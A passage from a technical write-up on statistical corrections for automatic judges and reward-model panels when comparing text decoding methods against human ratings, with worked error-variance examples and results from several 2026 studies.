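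| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

With an off-the-shelf scorer, a team planning 400 ratings could have used about 350 to 380 instead. Fine-tuning the reward models on votes about other language models helped, but it requires many existing votes on similar prompts.

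These scorers are old, but newer judges also often disagree with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the human preference in 68.34% of comparisons. At that agreement rate and the example's win rates, the simple correction would have a standard error of 2.9 points and the weighted one 2.3 points.

A team can use a small pilot to estimate how much automatic scores would reduce the number of human ratings it needs, but it should use the correlation between the two among replies to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for replies to 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 over all replies but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts got good replies, and this cancels when two decoding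 methods answer the same prompts. Squaring the overall correlation suggests a 22% reduction in ratings, while squaring the same-prompt correlation suggests 7%.

GPT-5 gave both replies the same score in about two-thirds of pairs, which was part of the problem. On a separate set of pairs, asking it to compare the replies directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised its agreement with the reference scores. A judge that compares texts in pairs is therefore likely to save more human ratings than one that scores each text separately.

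Simulations can make the saving in human ratings look larger. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten language models using 10,000 votes simulated with a reward model, plus a judge's scores on 30,000 more prompts. Adding the judge's scores reduced the squared error by 35.6% and narrowed the confidence intervals by 19%. But the reward model's choices are probably easier to predict than people's.

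Sargent and colleagues also show that the correction can fail when raters mostly see the comparisons that look closest or most important. With votes concentrated on the leading models, a standard form of prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals that almost never contained the true gap for at least one pair of models. They fixed this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair would be chosen. In a small decoding study, it is simpler to choose the pairs at random.

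Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when strong models judged much weaker ones. They also show that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee a small bias. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of pairs can still misestimate the win rate by 15 percentage points if all its mistakes favor the same method.

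Estimates from a very small set of human ratings stay imprecise even with a good correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested several corrections on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using a tenth of the votes as human labels. Those 41 to 49 votes per rival give a standard error of 7 to 8 percentage points on their own. A correction that saves 12% of the human labels would reduce that error by about half a point.

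### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report a much larger saving, a 14-fold reduction in cost. In their method, a cheap judge scores every reply, and a small set of replies also gets more expensive labels. The method fits a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score, never letting a higher score predict a lower label. The curve can also account for a reply's length. The method then applies the curve to every reply and, as in prediction-powered inference, adds the average remaining error on the labelled replies.

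The test of this method used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give unhelpful replies. With labels for 5% of the prompts, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. Averaged over all sample sizes and label shares, the correction improved the ranking only a little, from 91% of pairs in the right order with the uncorrected judge to 94%.

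The correction improved the scores themselves much more, reducing the typical error by 72%. The corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw judge scores never contained it.

The 14-fold cost reduction is an unreliable estimate of what a decoding team would save on human ratings, because the expensive labels came from GPT-5 rather than people. GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much as the judge, GPT-4.1 nano. The calculation also includes the cost of labels for only one of the five systems and reuses the curve for the other four. If each system needed its own labels, the reduction would be 8.8-fold.

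### Why a correction for greedy text fails on steered text

Reusing a correction across methods is risky when one of them searches for high scores. Suppose people rate only greedy text and find that the judge overstates its win rate against ordinary sampling by 2 points. Applying that correction to the steered method lowers its win rate from 62% to 60%, although ratings of its own text gave 54%. If a rival method without steering has a corrected win rate of 56%, the steered method now ranks first when it should rank second. Rating more greedy text would narrow the margin of error around 60% without moving the estimate closer to 54%.

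If the judge shares errors with the steering model, its bias also grows with the strength of the search. In the earlier normal example, with an error correlation of 0.5, the judge has no average bias on ordinary samples but overrates best-of-4 text by 0.36 and best-of-64 text by 0.83. Even a correction learned on best-of-4 text would remove less than half of the bias at n = 64. A team needs new ratings when it changes either the method or the strength of the search.

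*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a shared correction failing on real data, though for language models rather than decoding methods. The judge marked answers right or wrong, and the correction used its error rates. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as the share of right answers it accepted plus the share of wrong answers it rejected, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judging scores 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B. Sharing a correction between the two models led to a confident estimate that the more accurate model was worse. In simulations, a shared correction was worse than none when the difference in judge quality was large enough.

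Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing whether a correction transfers by collecting 50 to 200 labels for each new system and checking whether the average remaining error is zero. They stress that a correction can fail even when the prompts are identical, because the judge may misscore a new system's replies in a new way. The correction failed this test on the unhelpful system, which the corrected judge overrated by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. None of their systems searched for high-scoring text, so the three successful transfers provide little evidence about whether corrections transfer to steered decoding.

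The test can also miss a bias that matters. When the score is a win rate and the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs, 100 ratings measure the bias with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the test would often miss the 6-point difference between greedy and steered text in the example. It is safer to include the new ratings in the estimate than to rely on a passed test and reuse an old correction. If the team mainly wants to know which of two methods is better, raters can compare texts from the two methods directly, so that one set of ratings covers both.

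### Panels of scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors peculiar to each one but not the errors they share, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models. Afrin and Shihab, in their August 2026 analysis, calculate how much error remains. In the simplest case, each scorer's error is the sum of a part c that all the scorers share and a part u of its own. For J scorers,

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

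average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Suppose the error that all scorers share and the independent error of each scorer both have a variance of 0.5. A single scorer then has an error variance of 1. Averaging four scorers reduces it to 0.625, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505, of which 0.5 is shared error.

The disagreement formula doesn't include c, so a panel whose scorers disagree less isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose the shared part has a variance of 0.1 in a second panel of four, and each scorer's own part has a variance of 0.9. These scorers disagree more than the first four (0.675 against 0.375), but their average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.325 instead of 0.625.

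The shared error matters more when the panel's scores also guide decoding. If the errors are normally distributed and the average score has error variance v, the score of the text chosen by best-of-n is too high by at most √(2v × log n) on average. At n = 16, this limit is 2.35 for one scorer and 1.86 for the first panel of four. Adding more scorers cannot reduce it below 1.67.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, a panel of four real reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, where panels chose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems, using five scorers instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overrating. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average at finding correct answers.

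Measuring the shared error requires labels from outside the panel, but one human rating per text isn't enough. Subtracting a noisy rating from every scorer's score adds the same noise to all of them, and this noise can't be distinguished from shared error. If the rating's noise has a variance of 0.5, the first panel's error variance appears to be 1.125 instead of 0.625.

Two independent ratings of each text solve this. The team subtracts each rating from the panel's average to get two estimates of the panel's error, then calculates their covariance. The raters' noise is unrelated, so it does not contribute to the covariance, which is 0.625. In simulations, this method came within 0.002 of the true value. It fails if both raters share a bias with the scorers, such as a preference for long replies, because that bias then counts as quality. The second rating should come from a different kind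 of source, such as an expert with time to check the facts.

This calculation needs far more data than correcting a win rate. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the guaranteed limit on the panel's error was too loose to be useful, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. The 400 ratings in the worked example were enough to measure the judge's 8-point bias with a standard error of 2.5 points. A team that can collect a few hundred human ratings should collect them on the texts its decoding method produced and use the panel's average score as the judge. If averaging improves the panel's correlation with human ratings, the correction needs fewer of them. The human ratings also remove the average bias that the scorers share.
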